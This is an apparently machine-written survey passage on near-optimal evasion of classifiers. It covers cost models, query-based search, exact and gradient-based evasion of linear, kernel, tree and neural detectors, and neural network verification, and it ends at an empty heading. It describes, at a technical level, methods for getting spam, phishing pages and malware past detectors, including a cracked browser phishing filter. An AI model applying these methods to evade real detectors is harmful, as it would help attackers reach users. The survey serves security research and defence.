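# Near-optimal evasion of classifiers: how cheaply an informed adversary can escape detection

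## The evasion problem and how its difficulty is measured

Near-optimal evasion is a problem in adversarial machine learning, the study of learning systems that face an opponent. An adversary wants to get something past a detector, such as a spam filter or a program that monitors a network for intrusions, while giving up as little as possible. Researchers study how small that sacrifice can be, how many trial inputs the adversary needs to come close to the minimum, and which detectors make the search long.

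Spam is the standard example of evasion. A webmail provider's filter blocks the message that a spammer has found sells best. The spammer opens an account with the same provider, sends altered versions of the message to it and checks which ones reach the inbox. The experiments in *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) assume such a test account. The spammer could easily get an unrelated message through, such as a note about the weather, but it wouldn't sell anything. It is harder to find a version that passes the filter and keeps most of the original's effectiveness.

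The detector is a classifier, a function that labels every input either malicious or harmless. It operates on features, which are numbers computed from the input, such as how often each word occurs in an email. With D features, every input becomes a point in a D-dimensional feature space, which the classifier divides into two parts. A positive instance is a point that the classifier labels malicious, and a negative instance is one that it labels harmless, even if it is a spam message. The input that the adversary would most like to use, here the original sales message, is the target instance, written x^A. It is positive, since otherwise the adversary could send it unchanged. A membership query means submitting one input and learning only its label, as the adversary does with each email to the test account.

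Evasion changes the input without changing the classifier, whereas poisoning corrupts the examples from which the classifier learns. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) places evasion among "exploratory" attacks and poisoning among "causative" ones.

Work on the problem grew out of spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues computed the best disguise for a spammer who knows the filter completely, then modified the filter to catch it. In 2005, Lowd and Meek, who thought complete knowledge unrealistic, asked what an adversary could achieve by experiment. Their main results concern linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, extended the theory to classifiers whose positive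 or negative set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The group gave a fuller account in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), published in a journal in 2012. A separate and far larger literature began in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to an image could make a deep neural network misidentify the object in it. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, object to dating the field from that discovery. They argue that the disguised spam of 2004 and 2005 already consisted of adversarial examples, as researchers now call such altered inputs, and that much of the later work rediscovered known phenomena.

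### What the adversary knows

In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer knows the exact classifier. Such an adversary needs no queries because it can test inputs on its own copy, but the computation needed to evade detection can still be hard. Biggio and Roli call this the perfect-knowledge or white-box setting and recommend it as a worst case, since the damage it allows is an upper bound on what a less informed attacker could do.

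The central model of the theory gives the adversary less information. The adversary knows the classifier family, for example "all linear classifiers on these features", but not which member is in use, and can learn more only through membership queries. Each answer is a single bit that rules out the members that would have given the other label. If the family has only one member, the adversary needs no queries, as in the white-box setting. A larger and more varied family may require more queries.

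An adversary may also have data. The position paper *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, distinguishes three cases: the adversary's samples may be part of the actual training data, come from the same distribution, or come from a somewhat distorted version of it. In each case the adversary can train a substitute model, an approximate copy of the detector, and study it without sending anything to the real one. The paper raises the open question of how far the copy can be trusted. If the minimum cost of evasion is about the same for the copy as for the original, the adversary can start the search with a good estimate of that cost, and in particular with a lower bound, which is harder to establish by queries than an upper bound.

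Finally, some detectors return a numerical score along with the label, such as "spam, 0.93", which can give the adversary much more information than the one bit from a membership query. A linear score has the form w₁x₁ + … + w_D x_D + b, with D weights and one constant, so there are D+1 unknowns. Nelson and colleagues point out that D+1 queries at suitable points give enough equations to solve for all of them. An adversary could therefore recover a linear filter with 1,000 features from 1,001 exact scores, and would then be in the white-box setting.

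These kinds of knowledge combine, and a real adversary usually has some of each. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They advise designers to assume that the adversary knows the learning algorithm. They also doubt that features can be kept secret, since many detectors for the same task use the same well-known ones. Training data is easier to protect, though not perfectly, since anyone can send spam to a spam filter and so contribute to what it learns. Huang and colleagues also warn that assuming an adversary who knows everything makes the analysis too pessimistic to guide a design.

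Claims about attackers who know nothing also deserve some suspicion. Biggio and Roli observe that even in a black-box attack, the adversary knows what the detector is for and roughly which features matter. For example, adding code that never executes to a malicious program has no effect on a detector that monitors what programs do when they run, so the attacker has to know which kind of detector it is to make a useful change.

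Nelson and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the feature space, can query any point in it, and starts with one known negative instance x⁻ besides the target. They also assume that the classifier is deterministic and stays fixed during the attack. They acknowledge that full knowledge of the features and unrestricted queries may be unrealistic in some settings, but assume them to study a worst-case adversary. Lowd and Meek let their adversary query arbitrary instances and give it a cost function over instances, which they call an idealisation. They do this to separate the difficulty of the search from the difficulty of learning the features.

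### What an evasion costs

An adversarial cost function A gives every input a number, zero or greater, for what the adversary loses by using that input instead of the target instance. The definition allows any such function. The theorems mostly concern a weighted distance from the target, the weighted ℓp cost:

A(x) = ( c₁·|x₁ − x₁^A|^p + … + c_D·|x_D − x_D^A|^p )^(1/p)

Each feature's weight expresses how much the adversary minds changing it, and the exponent p governs how changes to several features combine. With p = 1 the cost is the sum of the weighted changes, with p = 2 it is a weighted straight-line distance, and as p grows the largest single change dominates. Most of the theory uses p = 1, which Lowd and Meek call a linear cost function. In spam, this means that each word added, removed or garbled makes the message a little worse, and removing the product's name does more damage than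 removing another word. If all weights are 1 and the features record which words are present, the cost is the number of words changed.

For example, suppose a spam filter gives a message 3 points for each mention of a product and 2 for each pressing word such as "urgent", and blocks the message if the total exceeds 9. The spammer's original has two mentions and four pressing words, so it scores 14. Deleting a mention costs the spammer 4, and deleting a pressing word costs 1. Deleting two pressing words lowers the score to 10, so the message is still blocked. Deleting three lowers it to 8, and the message passes at a cost of 3. Deleting one mention and one pressing word lowers the score to 9, which also passes, but at a cost of 5.

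The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost of any negative instance, for a given classifier and cost function. In the toy example it is 3. The exact definition takes the greatest lower bound of the costs,

MAC(f, A) = inf { A(x) : x is a negative instance of f },

because in a continuous space the adversary can sometimes get closer and closer to a limit without ever reaching it. An adversary who learns only labels can rarely hit the minimum exactly, and has little reason to insist on it. The theory therefore settles for an ε-IMAC, a negative instance whose cost is at most (1+ε) times the MAC. (IMAC stands for "instance of minimal adversarial cost".) In the example, deleting all four pressing words costs 4, which is a third more than necessary, so that message is an ε-IMAC for ε = 1/3 and for anything larger. The message at cost 5 qualifies only from ε = 2/3 upwards. Lowd and Meek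 write the factor as a single number and speak of a k-IMAC, with k = 1+ε, so their 2-IMAC is a negative instance that costs at most twice the minimum.

An infinite weight makes a feature immutable. For example, if a spammer's message has to contain the link to the shop, every version without the link has infinite cost. The adversary then searches only among inputs that agree with the target on that feature. If all of those are positive, the MAC is infinite and no acceptable evasion exists. The known negative instance must also agree with the target on that feature, or it gives no information about the cost of an acceptable evasion. A weight of zero marks a feature that the adversary can change at no cost, such as the number of exclamation marks. A filter that relied on exclamation marks alone would have a MAC of zero, however accurate it was on past spam.

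In one degenerate case, the target instance lies exactly on the boundary of the positive set, so it is positive but has negative instances arbitrarily close to it. Their costs get arbitrarily close to zero, so the MAC is 0, and an ε-IMAC would have to cost at most (1+ε) × 0 = 0. If all weights are above zero, only the target itself costs nothing, and the target is positive, so no ε-IMAC exists for any ε. Nelson and colleagues exclude this case by requiring some positive lower bound on the MAC, which amounts to placing the target in the interior of the positive set. This does no harm to the theory's purpose, because an adversary in the excluded case needs only an arbitrarily small change in the right direction to evade detection.

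### How near is near-optimal

A guarantee of the form "at most 10% more than the minimum" is multiplicative. An additive guarantee instead allows a negative instance's cost to exceed the MAC by no more than a fixed amount η. Additive near-optimality has an advantage in the degenerate case just described, because finding an evasion that costs less than η is still a meaningful goal there.

A worse defect of the additive criterion is that its tolerance, η, has a unit. Suppose a spammer measures costs in dollars and wants an evasion within 0.1 of the minimum, or ten cents. If the same costs are measured in cents, 0.1 means a tenth of a cent, and an evasion that met the old standard may fail the new one even though the filter and the message are unchanged. Multiplicative near-optimality avoids this problem because the ratio between two costs is the same in dollars and in cents. When the cost is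 a norm, rescaling every feature by a common factor doesn't affect multiplicative near-optimality either, because it rescales every cost by that factor. Nelson and colleagues conclude that under the additive criterion, the choice of units determines whether a given level of accuracy is attainable at all.

Adding a flat fee to every cost, however, does not affect the additive criterion. If every evasion also requires a new $50 account, costs of $10 and $11 become $60 and $61. The difference is still $1, but the relative excess falls from 10% to under 2%. Which criterion suits an adversary therefore depends partly on which costs the adversary counts. But a distance to the target includes no flat fee, and comparing detectors with quite different features requires a measure without units, so researchers mainly use ε.

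To find a negative instance that costs at most (1+ε)·MAC, the adversary narrows the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the MAC. The upper bound C⁻ is the lowest cost of any negative instance found so far. The lower bound C⁺ is a cost up to which the adversary knows every instance is positive. The search can stop once C⁻/C⁺ ≤ 1+ε, because the lowest-cost negative instance found then costs C⁻ ≤ (1+ε)·C⁺ ≤ (1+ε)·MAC.

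The squeezing is a binary search, with one twist. Since the ratio of the bounds has to shrink, the adversary tests their geometric mean, C = √(C⁺·C⁻), which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. If some negative instance turns up at cost C or less, C becomes the new upper bound. If there is none, C becomes the new lower bound. Either way the new ratio is the square root of the old one. Starting from G₀ = C₀⁻/C₀⁺, the ratio after t steps is G₀^(1/2^t). The search can stop when

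G₀^(1/2^t) ≤ 1+ε, or equivalently 2^t ≥ log₂ G₀ / log₂(1+ε),

and taking logarithms once more, then rounding up, gives the number of steps:

L_ε = ⌈ log₂ ( log₂ G₀ / log₂(1+ε) ) ⌉

Take initial bounds of 1 and 100 and ε = 0.1. Then log₂ 100 is about 6.64 and log₂ 1.1 about 0.1375. Their quotient is 48.3, whose logarithm is 5.59, and so L_ε = 6. If the MAC happens to be 37, the search runs like this:

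| Step | Cost tested | Negative instance at or below it? | New bounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | no | 10 to 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 31.6 | no | 31.6 to 100 | 3.16 |
| 3 | 56.2 | yes | 31.6 to 56.2 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 42.2 | yes | 31.6 to 42.2 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 36.5 | no | 36.5 to 42.2 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 39.2 | yes | 36.5 to 39.2 | 1.07 |

The adversary ends with an evasion at cost 39.2 and a guarantee that it is within 7.5% of the minimum. (It is in fact about 6% above.)

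L_ε grows slowly. Squaring the initial ratio, for example from 100 to 10,000, adds exactly one step, and an initial ratio of a trillion needs only nine steps for ε = 0.1. Demanding 1% instead of 10% in the original example also brings the number to nine. For small ε the formula is close to log₂(1/ε) plus a term that depends only on the starting bounds, which is why Nelson and colleagues write L_ε = log(1/ε) in their position paper. The shorter form shows how the number of steps grows as ε shrinks, but it gives the wrong count in a worked case, yielding a little over 3 for ε = 0.1.

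The additive search uses the arithmetic midpoint and takes ⌈log₂((C₀⁻ − C₀⁺)/η)⌉ steps. With bounds of 1 and 100 and η = 0.1, it takes 10 steps. If the same costs are restated in cents and η stays at 0.1, it takes 17.

One step of the search can take more than one query. Along a single line out from the target that crosses from positive to negative only once, one query is enough for each step. In a space of many dimensions, the lower bound is harder to prove. A single negative answer at cost C proves that the MAC is at most C, but to prove that it is more than C, the adversary has to rule out infinitely many directions. The number of queries this takes depends on the shape of the positive set, so it differs between families of classifiers.

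### When a family counts as easy to evade

Nelson and colleagues call a family of classifiers ε-IMAC searchable, under a given family of cost functions, if an algorithm can find an ε-IMAC for every classifier and cost function in the two families, using a number of membership queries at most polynomial in D and L_ε. For a detector with 100 features, a polynomial count such as D² is 10,000 queries, while an exponential count of 2^D is more than 10³⁰.

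A single algorithm must work for every classifier in the family. Nelson and colleagues, like Lowd and Meek in their definition of the approximate version, write "for all classifiers" before "there is an algorithm". Taken literally, that order would allow a different algorithm for each classifier, which could output a suitable evasion without querying the classifier at all. Clearly neither group means this, and the algorithms in both papers are general.

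Whether a family of classifiers is searchable depends on the cost function as well as the classifiers. Lowd and Meek note that if every input has the same cost to the adversary, the negative instance it already knows is optimal, so it needs no queries, whatever the classifier. If queries can efficiently reveal the classifier's exact parameters, the family is searchable under any well-behaved cost function, because the adversary can then search for a low-cost negative instance offline.

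The definition also makes a proof that a family is searchable more informative about a particular detector than a proof that it is not. If a family is searchable, the adversary succeeds against every member, including the one in use. If it is not, every algorithm fails against some member, but the detector in use may be nothing like that member. Nelson and colleagues write in their position paper that lower bounds on the number of probes "provide significant evidence of effective security". That holds for the family in the worst case, but the bounds are much weaker evidence that a particular filter, trained on particular mail, is secure.

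Lowd and Meek's original notion was "ACRE learnable", where ACRE stands for adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The strict form requires finding an instance of exactly minimal cost, and the relaxed form, "ACRE k-learnable", requires finding a k-IMAC. The notion differs from searchability mainly in what the number of queries may depend on. Lowd and Meek allow it to grow polynomially with the number of features, the encoded size of the known instances, and the encoded size of the classifier, which is the number of digits needed to write down its parameters. They include the classifier's size because their method compares the weights of a linear classifier by searching along one feature at a time, and the search needs more queries if one weight is a billion times another. Extreme weights take more digits to write down, so the limit on queries rises as well.

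Nelson and colleagues drop the classifier's size from the measure of difficulty. Some of the classifiers they want to cover have no fixed list of parameters, so their "encoded size" is not well defined, and they see no clear reason why the length of a description should determine how hard a classifier is to evade. The objection is a good one, as a simple example shows. A detector for inputs with n yes-or-no features could be a table of 2^n entries that lists the label of every possible input. An adversary who queries every input then uses a number of queries polynomial in the size of the classifier, so the family counts as ACRE learnable, even though no one could carry out that attack with 100 features. A measure based on D and L_ε does not count the attack as efficient. Awkward scales still affect the newer definition, but only through the initial ratio G₀, which has little effect on L_ε.

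A smaller difference between the two settings is where the adversary starts. Lowd and Meek's adversary starts with a positive instance that need not be the target, while Nelson and colleagues use the target itself, which simplifies the search. They concede that this also makes the adversary easier to spot, since the queries cluster around the message the adversary wants to send, but they set the problem aside because they want to analyse the best possible attack, not design a stealthy one. They also drop the term "reverse engineering" because their algorithms find a near-optimal evasion while leaving most of the decision boundary unknown.

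### Is the cost really a distance?

All the work described so far measures the adversary's loss by an input's distance from the target in feature space. Lowd and Meek say they chose this class of functions because it is easy to analyse and still covers interesting cases. It describes spam reasonably well but is a rather poor fit for exploits.

For spam, the distance between two messages can fail to reflect how much their meanings differ. Barreno and colleagues, in explaining a poisoning attack, give the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and the reshuffled "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that registers only which words are present represents both as the same point, so their distance is zero under any choice of weights, even though the second is consumer advice. Conversely, swapping a word for a synonym counts as two changes, one word removed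 and another added, though the pitch may lose nothing. Weights also cannot express that removing either of two words is harmless but removing both ruins the pitch, because each weight applies to a single feature.

A change to an exploit matters to the intruder mostly if it stops the exploit from working. The position paper mentions an intruder who pads an attack with instructions that do nothing, or replaces system calls with equivalent ones. Adding a thousand idle instructions may move the program far in feature space with almost no loss to the intruder, while changing one essential instruction moves it only slightly but makes it useless. The direction of a change also matters. Biggio and Roli note that for some malware detectors the attacker can only increase certain feature values, because adding code that never runs is safe but removing code may break the program. A weighted ℓp cost treats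 equal increases and decreases the same, and an infinite weight would forbid both.

The intruder may also have several exploits that would do equally well. The right measure is then the distance to the nearest of them, and measuring from one favourite makes the MAC too high. Synonyms and idle instructions also lead to overestimates, because using them loses the adversary less than the distance suggests. These are the errors a defender should worry about. If an algorithm finds an evasion at a short distance, someone can check whether the message still sells or the exploit still runs. A proof that no such evasion can be found has no similar check, and it doesn't cover edits that are long in feature space but lose the adversary little in practice.

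Even a perfect cost function would leave out two things the adversary cares about: whether evasion is worthwhile and how much effort the search takes. If the MAC is 3 and the original message was worth 2 to the spammer, even an ε-IMAC with a very small ε is a loss, and the spammer does better to send nothing. Nelson and colleagues describe the number of queries as a second cost, because queries use up resources and arouse suspicion, and spammers respond by spreading them over several accounts or slowing them down. The theory fixes how close to the MAC the evasion must be and then counts the queries needed to find it. An actual spammer would trade one cost against the other, and might well accept an evasion 50% above the MAC if improving it further meant sending another ten thousand emails to the test account.

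## Finding the cheapest evasion when the classifier is fully known

An adversary who knows the classifier exactly does not need to query it, only to minimise A(x) over all negative instances x. How hard this is depends on the kind of classifier. For a linear classifier, a single division gives the MAC. For ensembles of decision trees and for neural networks, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the model, and most researchers doubt that one exists. The defender also knows the classifier, and can do the same computation to find the lowest A(x) that a fully informed adversary could achieve.

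### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier labels an input positive if its score, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_D x_D, exceeds a threshold T. To evade it, the adversary has to lower the score by the gap s = w·x^A − T. Write the evading input as x^A − δ, so that the change δ must satisfy w·δ ≥ s. If the cost is the unweighted ℓp distance, Hölder's inequality limits how far a change of a given size can lower the score:

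w·δ ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The factor ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of the weights. Every evasion therefore costs at least s/‖w‖_q, and since some change always turns the inequality into an equality, this is the minimum:

MAC = (w·x^A − T) / ‖w‖_q

The dual norm is the largest absolute weight for ℓ1 costs, the Euclidean length of w for ℓ2 costs, and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ costs. For example, suppose w = (2, 1, 0.5), the threshold is 3 and the target is (2, 1, 2). The target scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the gap to the threshold is 3.

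| Cost | Dual norm of w | MAC | Cheapest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | 1.5 | (0.5, 1, 2) |
| ℓ2 | √5.25 ≈ 2.29 | 1.31 | (0.86, 0.43, 1.71) |
| ℓ∞ | 3.5 | 0.86 | (1.14, 0.14, 1.14) |

Under ℓ1, the adversary changes only the feature with the largest weight. Under ℓ∞, only the largest change counts, so the adversary lowers all three features by the same amount.

If the features have different costs c₁, …, c_D, the formula still holds once each weight wᵢ is divided by cᵢ^(1/p). For ℓ1 the divisor is cᵢ, so the best feature to change is the one that lowers the score most per unit of cost. If changing the first feature now costs 5 per unit, the three ratios become 0.4, 1 and 0.5. The second feature is then the best one to change, and the MAC rises from 1.5 to 3.

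That evasion lowers the second feature from 1 to −2, which is impossible if the feature counts words. If no feature can go below zero, the adversary lowers the second feature to 0 (cost 1), then the third to 0 (cost 2), and must then lower the first by 0.5 (cost 2.5) to take the last point off the score. The MAC is then 5.5. Requiring whole-word changes can also raise the MAC. For the toy spam filter in the previous section, the formula gives 2.5, but the MAC is 3 because the spammer can't delete half a word. Restrictions like these only remove possible evasions, so the formula still gives a lower bound.

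The formula also implies that, under ℓ1 costs, a classifier that relies heavily on a few features is easy to evade, because its dual norm is large relative to the gap it achieves. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) compared two linear classifiers that tell handwritten 2s from 6s, both with a 1.5% error rate. The one trained with a penalty that drives many weights to zero was considerably easier to evade, which they attributed to the large weights left on a few pixels.

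*Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) showed that full knowledge of a linear filter was realistic even for Google Chrome, a browser with over a billion users. Chrome's phishing filter ran on the user's own computer, where an attacker could study it. The filter was a logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its total into a probability, with 2,130 weighted rules and a threshold of 0.5. Google had stored the features as hashes, but the researchers still recovered 1,807 of the rules completely. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all 100 got past the filter.

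Most of the pages needed few changes. When Liang and colleagues added only features of a page's structure, such as its links, they needed 2.2 on average and never more than six. Adding six phrases to a fake bank login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. On the log-odds scale, on which the model adds up its rules, the page started about 6.6 above the threshold and the phrases lowered it by about 7.5. The researchers looked for sufficient changes and did not try to prove them minimal, so their counts are upper bounds on the number of changes needed.

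### Kernel classifiers and gradient descent

A support vector machine (SVM) can be linear, but with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel its score is a sum of bumps centred on training examples:

g(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a harmless one, αᵢ is the weight the example receives in training, and γ sets how narrow the bumps are. An input is negative if g(x) < 0. The boundary can curve around clusters of examples, and no formula gives the point on it nearest to the target. But the slope of g is easy to compute, and an attacker can follow it downhill. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes how to do this.

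The attacker fixes a budget d_max and looks for the input with the lowest score within that distance of the target. The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the budget at which this lowest score first drops below zero. The attacker seeks the lowest score rather than the nearest crossing point because a defender could catch an input that only just crosses by moving the threshold slightly. The attack starts at the target and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the score falls fastest. If a step leads outside the budget, the attacker moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region. The attack stops when further steps no longer lower the score.

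Such a descent can end in a hollow where the score is still positive. It can also get stuck on a plain far from all the training data, where the slope is practically zero. Biggio and colleagues therefore minimise a modified score,

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

in which the sum runs over n harmless examples. Each contributes another bump, of width h, so the sum is large where harmless examples are dense, and subtracting it pulls the input towards them. The parameter λ sets the strength of the pull. The term gives the descent a direction where g is flat, and leads it to places where g is usually negative. The drawback is that the path is less direct, so the attacker may end up changing more than necessary.

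In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Biggio and colleagues altered a 3 until a linear SVM labelled it a 7. With the extra term, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. Without it, the result hardly resembled a 7, though the SVM reliably labelled it as one.

Their main experiment, now mostly of historical interest, used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The features were counts of how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. Since removing embedded objects can corrupt a PDF, the attacker could only add keywords. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of harmless files. An attacker with full knowledge evaded the linear SVM almost every time by adding five to ten keywords. Because a linear score has the same slope everywhere, the attack kept adding the keyword whose weight lowered the score most until its count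 reached the permitted maximum. The ℓ1 formula gives the same strategy.

The RBF SVM was somewhat harder to evade. A neural network seemed much harder because its score was nearly flat around most of the malicious files, so the descent stopped after a few steps or never started. Adding the density term let the researchers evade the network far more often, and one version of the RBF SVM too, but it made the attack on the linear SVM less effective by taking it along a less direct path. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, credits these experiments with first showing that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable to evasion, contrary to an earlier report.

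A successful descent gives an upper bound on the MAC, but a failed one gives no bound at all, as the flat neural network illustrates. Defenders who test a new detector with gradient attacks still have to avoid mistaking a failed attack for proof that the detector is hard to evade.

### Exact minimisation for tree ensembles

Gradient descent doesn't work on an ensemble of decision trees. Each tree consists of questions such as "is feature 7 below 0.4?", and the answers lead to a leaf that holds a number. The ensemble's score is the sum of these numbers across the trees. A tiny change to the input usually changes none of the answers, so the score is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the thresholds.

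Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding any negative instance of a tree ensemble, however far from the target, can be as hard as 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a whole list of clauses like "A or not B or C". Each clause can be translated into a tree. With 13 clauses, for example, each tree contributes −1 when its clause is true and +13 when it is false. An assignment that satisfies every clause scores −13, while one that fails even a single clause scores at least 13 − 12 = 1. The ensemble therefore has a negative instance exactly when the clauses have a solution. The adversary in the theory of evasion already has a negative instance, but if it is far from the target, deciding whether there is another one near the target can still be as hard as 3-SAT.

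This is a worst case, and the ensembles that people actually train may be easier. Kantchelian and colleagues computed exact minima for several by turning the search into a mixed-integer linear program, which means minimising a linear cost under linear constraints when some of the variables can only be 0 or 1. A single tree shows how the translation works. This is a version of their own example, with the signs reversed so that a score above zero means malicious:

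| Region | Score |
|---|---|
| x₀ < 1 | +2 |
| 1 ≤ x₀ < 2 | −1 |
| x₀ ≥ 2 and x₁ < 1 | +1 |
| x₀ ≥ 2 and x₁ ≥ 1 | −2 |

The target (0, 3) scores +2. Raising x₀ to 1 lowers the score to −1 at a cost of 1, and raising it to 2 lowers the score to −2 at a cost of 2, so the MAC is 1. With one tree, you can read this off the table. A thousand trees with 16 leaves each have 16^1000 combinations of leaves, most of them contradictory, and a solver needs a way to search them.

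The program has a 0/1 variable for the answer to each question: p₀ for "x₀ < 2", p₁ for "x₀ < 1" and p₂ for "x₁ < 1". The constraint p₁ ≤ p₀ rules out an x₀ that is below 1 but not below 2. Each leaf also has a variable that records whether the input ends there, and further constraints make the leaf variables match the answers and force the total score to the harmless side. The cost is also linear in these variables. If the cost is the number of features changed, it equals 1 − p₁ + p₂ for this target, because x₀ has to change only if p₁ = 0 and x₁ only if p₂ = 1.

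Solvers handle such programs by branch and bound. The solver first allows fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the cost of any real evasion. It then fixes one variable at 0 and at 1, solves both versions, and discards any branch whose bound is above the cost of the best evasion found so far. The solver has a lower and an upper bound on the MAC throughout the search, and it stops when the two meet.

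Kantchelian and colleagues applied this to 100 images of 2s and 6s. An ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees misclassified only 0.25% of test images, and a random forest of 80 trees only 0.20%, but these were the easiest models to evade under all four distance measures they tried (the number of changed pixels, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞). An RBF SVM appeared to be the hardest. The comparison is a little unfair to the trees because their minima are exact, while the figures for the RBF SVM and a neural network are only upper bounds found by search, so the true MACs of those two could be lower.

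Exact minimisation can also be too slow on trained models. For boosted trees retrained on altered digits to make them more robust, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine.

### Neural networks: bounds from above and below

The most common unit in the networks that researchers verify is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, z) from a weighted sum z of its inputs. Fixing which units have z above zero makes the network a linear function, so finding the cheapest ℓ1 or ℓ∞ evasion for that pattern is a linear program. But n units can have up to 2^n patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete.

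Their algorithm avoids checking most of the patterns by delaying the choice of whether each unit is on or off. It extends the simplex method for linear programs, lets some units violate the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when the repairs don't fix a unit. They used it to prove properties of 45 networks from a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, about ten times as many as earlier methods could handle. That allows 2^300, or about 10^90, patterns, so the algorithm evidently checked only a tiny fraction of them.

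A gradient attack on a neural network can supply only upper bounds on the MAC, while a verifier can also supply lower bounds. The verifier checks whether every input within cost r of the target has the same label as the target. A proof that they all do, called a certificate, establishes that the MAC is at least r. A counterexample is an evasion that costs at most r. The binary search in the previous section needs one of these two results at each step. Because a verifier works from the network's weights, a single run can cover every direction from the target, which a membership query cannot do.

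The leading verifiers compute bounds layer by layer and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose. Suppose a detector has one input x and labels it malicious if the score 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) is above zero. For the target x = 0, the MAC is 1.5. To certify r = 1, the verifier must show that the score stays above zero for all x from −1 to 1. Each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1 on this range, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to certify r = 1. The bound is loose because the two units are never active together. The verifier therefore splits the range at zero. For x ≥ 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the score is at least 0.5. The same bound holds for x ≤ 0 by symmetry, so the MAC is at least 1.

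The annual competition VNN-COMP gives a good idea of what verifiers can settle in practice. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, typically with one graphics card, and set a time limit for each question. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions in the main track and the runner-up settled 2,437. α,β-CROWN settled 1,493 of its questions with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. The best tools had converged on the approach just described, bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics cards.

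α,β-CROWN also came first among the 13 tools in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 3,618 questions about 553 networks. These are some of the benchmarks, with the average time limit for each question:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
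| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 100 seconds |
| Images, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Images, residual networks (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Images, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes |

The table describes the problems given to the tools, which score nothing for any they don't solve in time. Still, verification has advanced well beyond networks with 300 ReLUs, and tools are now routinely tested on networks the size of a modest malware classifier.

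The size of a network matters less than the size of the region around the target, though, and many of these regions are tiny. For the vision transformers, each pixel may change by 1/255, a single step of brightness. Even so, the benchmark's designers had to make the networks shallow and narrow, and the two models classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The designers also left out images for which a gradient attack found an evasion or a simple bound proved that none existed in the region, so only the cases these methods couldn't settle remain. In some of the VGG16 questions, only one pixel may vary. A certificate for such a small region gives a valid lower bound on the MAC, but it may be far below the true value.

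The regions also tend to have the wrong shape for the theory of evasion. Robustness questions usually let each feature vary within its own interval, which forms a box and corresponds to an ℓ∞ cost, whereas an ℓ1 budget limits the total size of the changes. The competition's file format could not express linear arithmetic constraints of that kind until a new version came out in 2026. A certificate for the box also covers an ℓ1 budget of the same size, since every change within the budget lies in the box. But the box lets every feature change by the full amount at once, so the certificate proves far more than the defender needs, and a verifier may well fail on the box when the ℓ1 question is easy to answer.

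Rounding can change a network's output near the boundary. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that changed a network's output on one machine but not on another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can refute another tool's proof only if it breaks the property exactly, in one fixed software environment. The MAC of a detector that runs on several kinds of hardware is therefore well defined only up to rounding error.

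Verifiers can also be wrong. Under the stricter of two scoring rules in 2025, Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, 55 of them from a tool whose developer describes its proofs as unsound. A false certificate would lead a defender to overestimate the MAC, and on a hard question there may be no other tool that can expose the error. The competition therefore includes networks with planted counterexamples, some of which gradient attacks have trouble finding. If a tool claims to have proved a property that has a planted counterexample, that indicates a bug.

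## Linear classifiers known only through their answers

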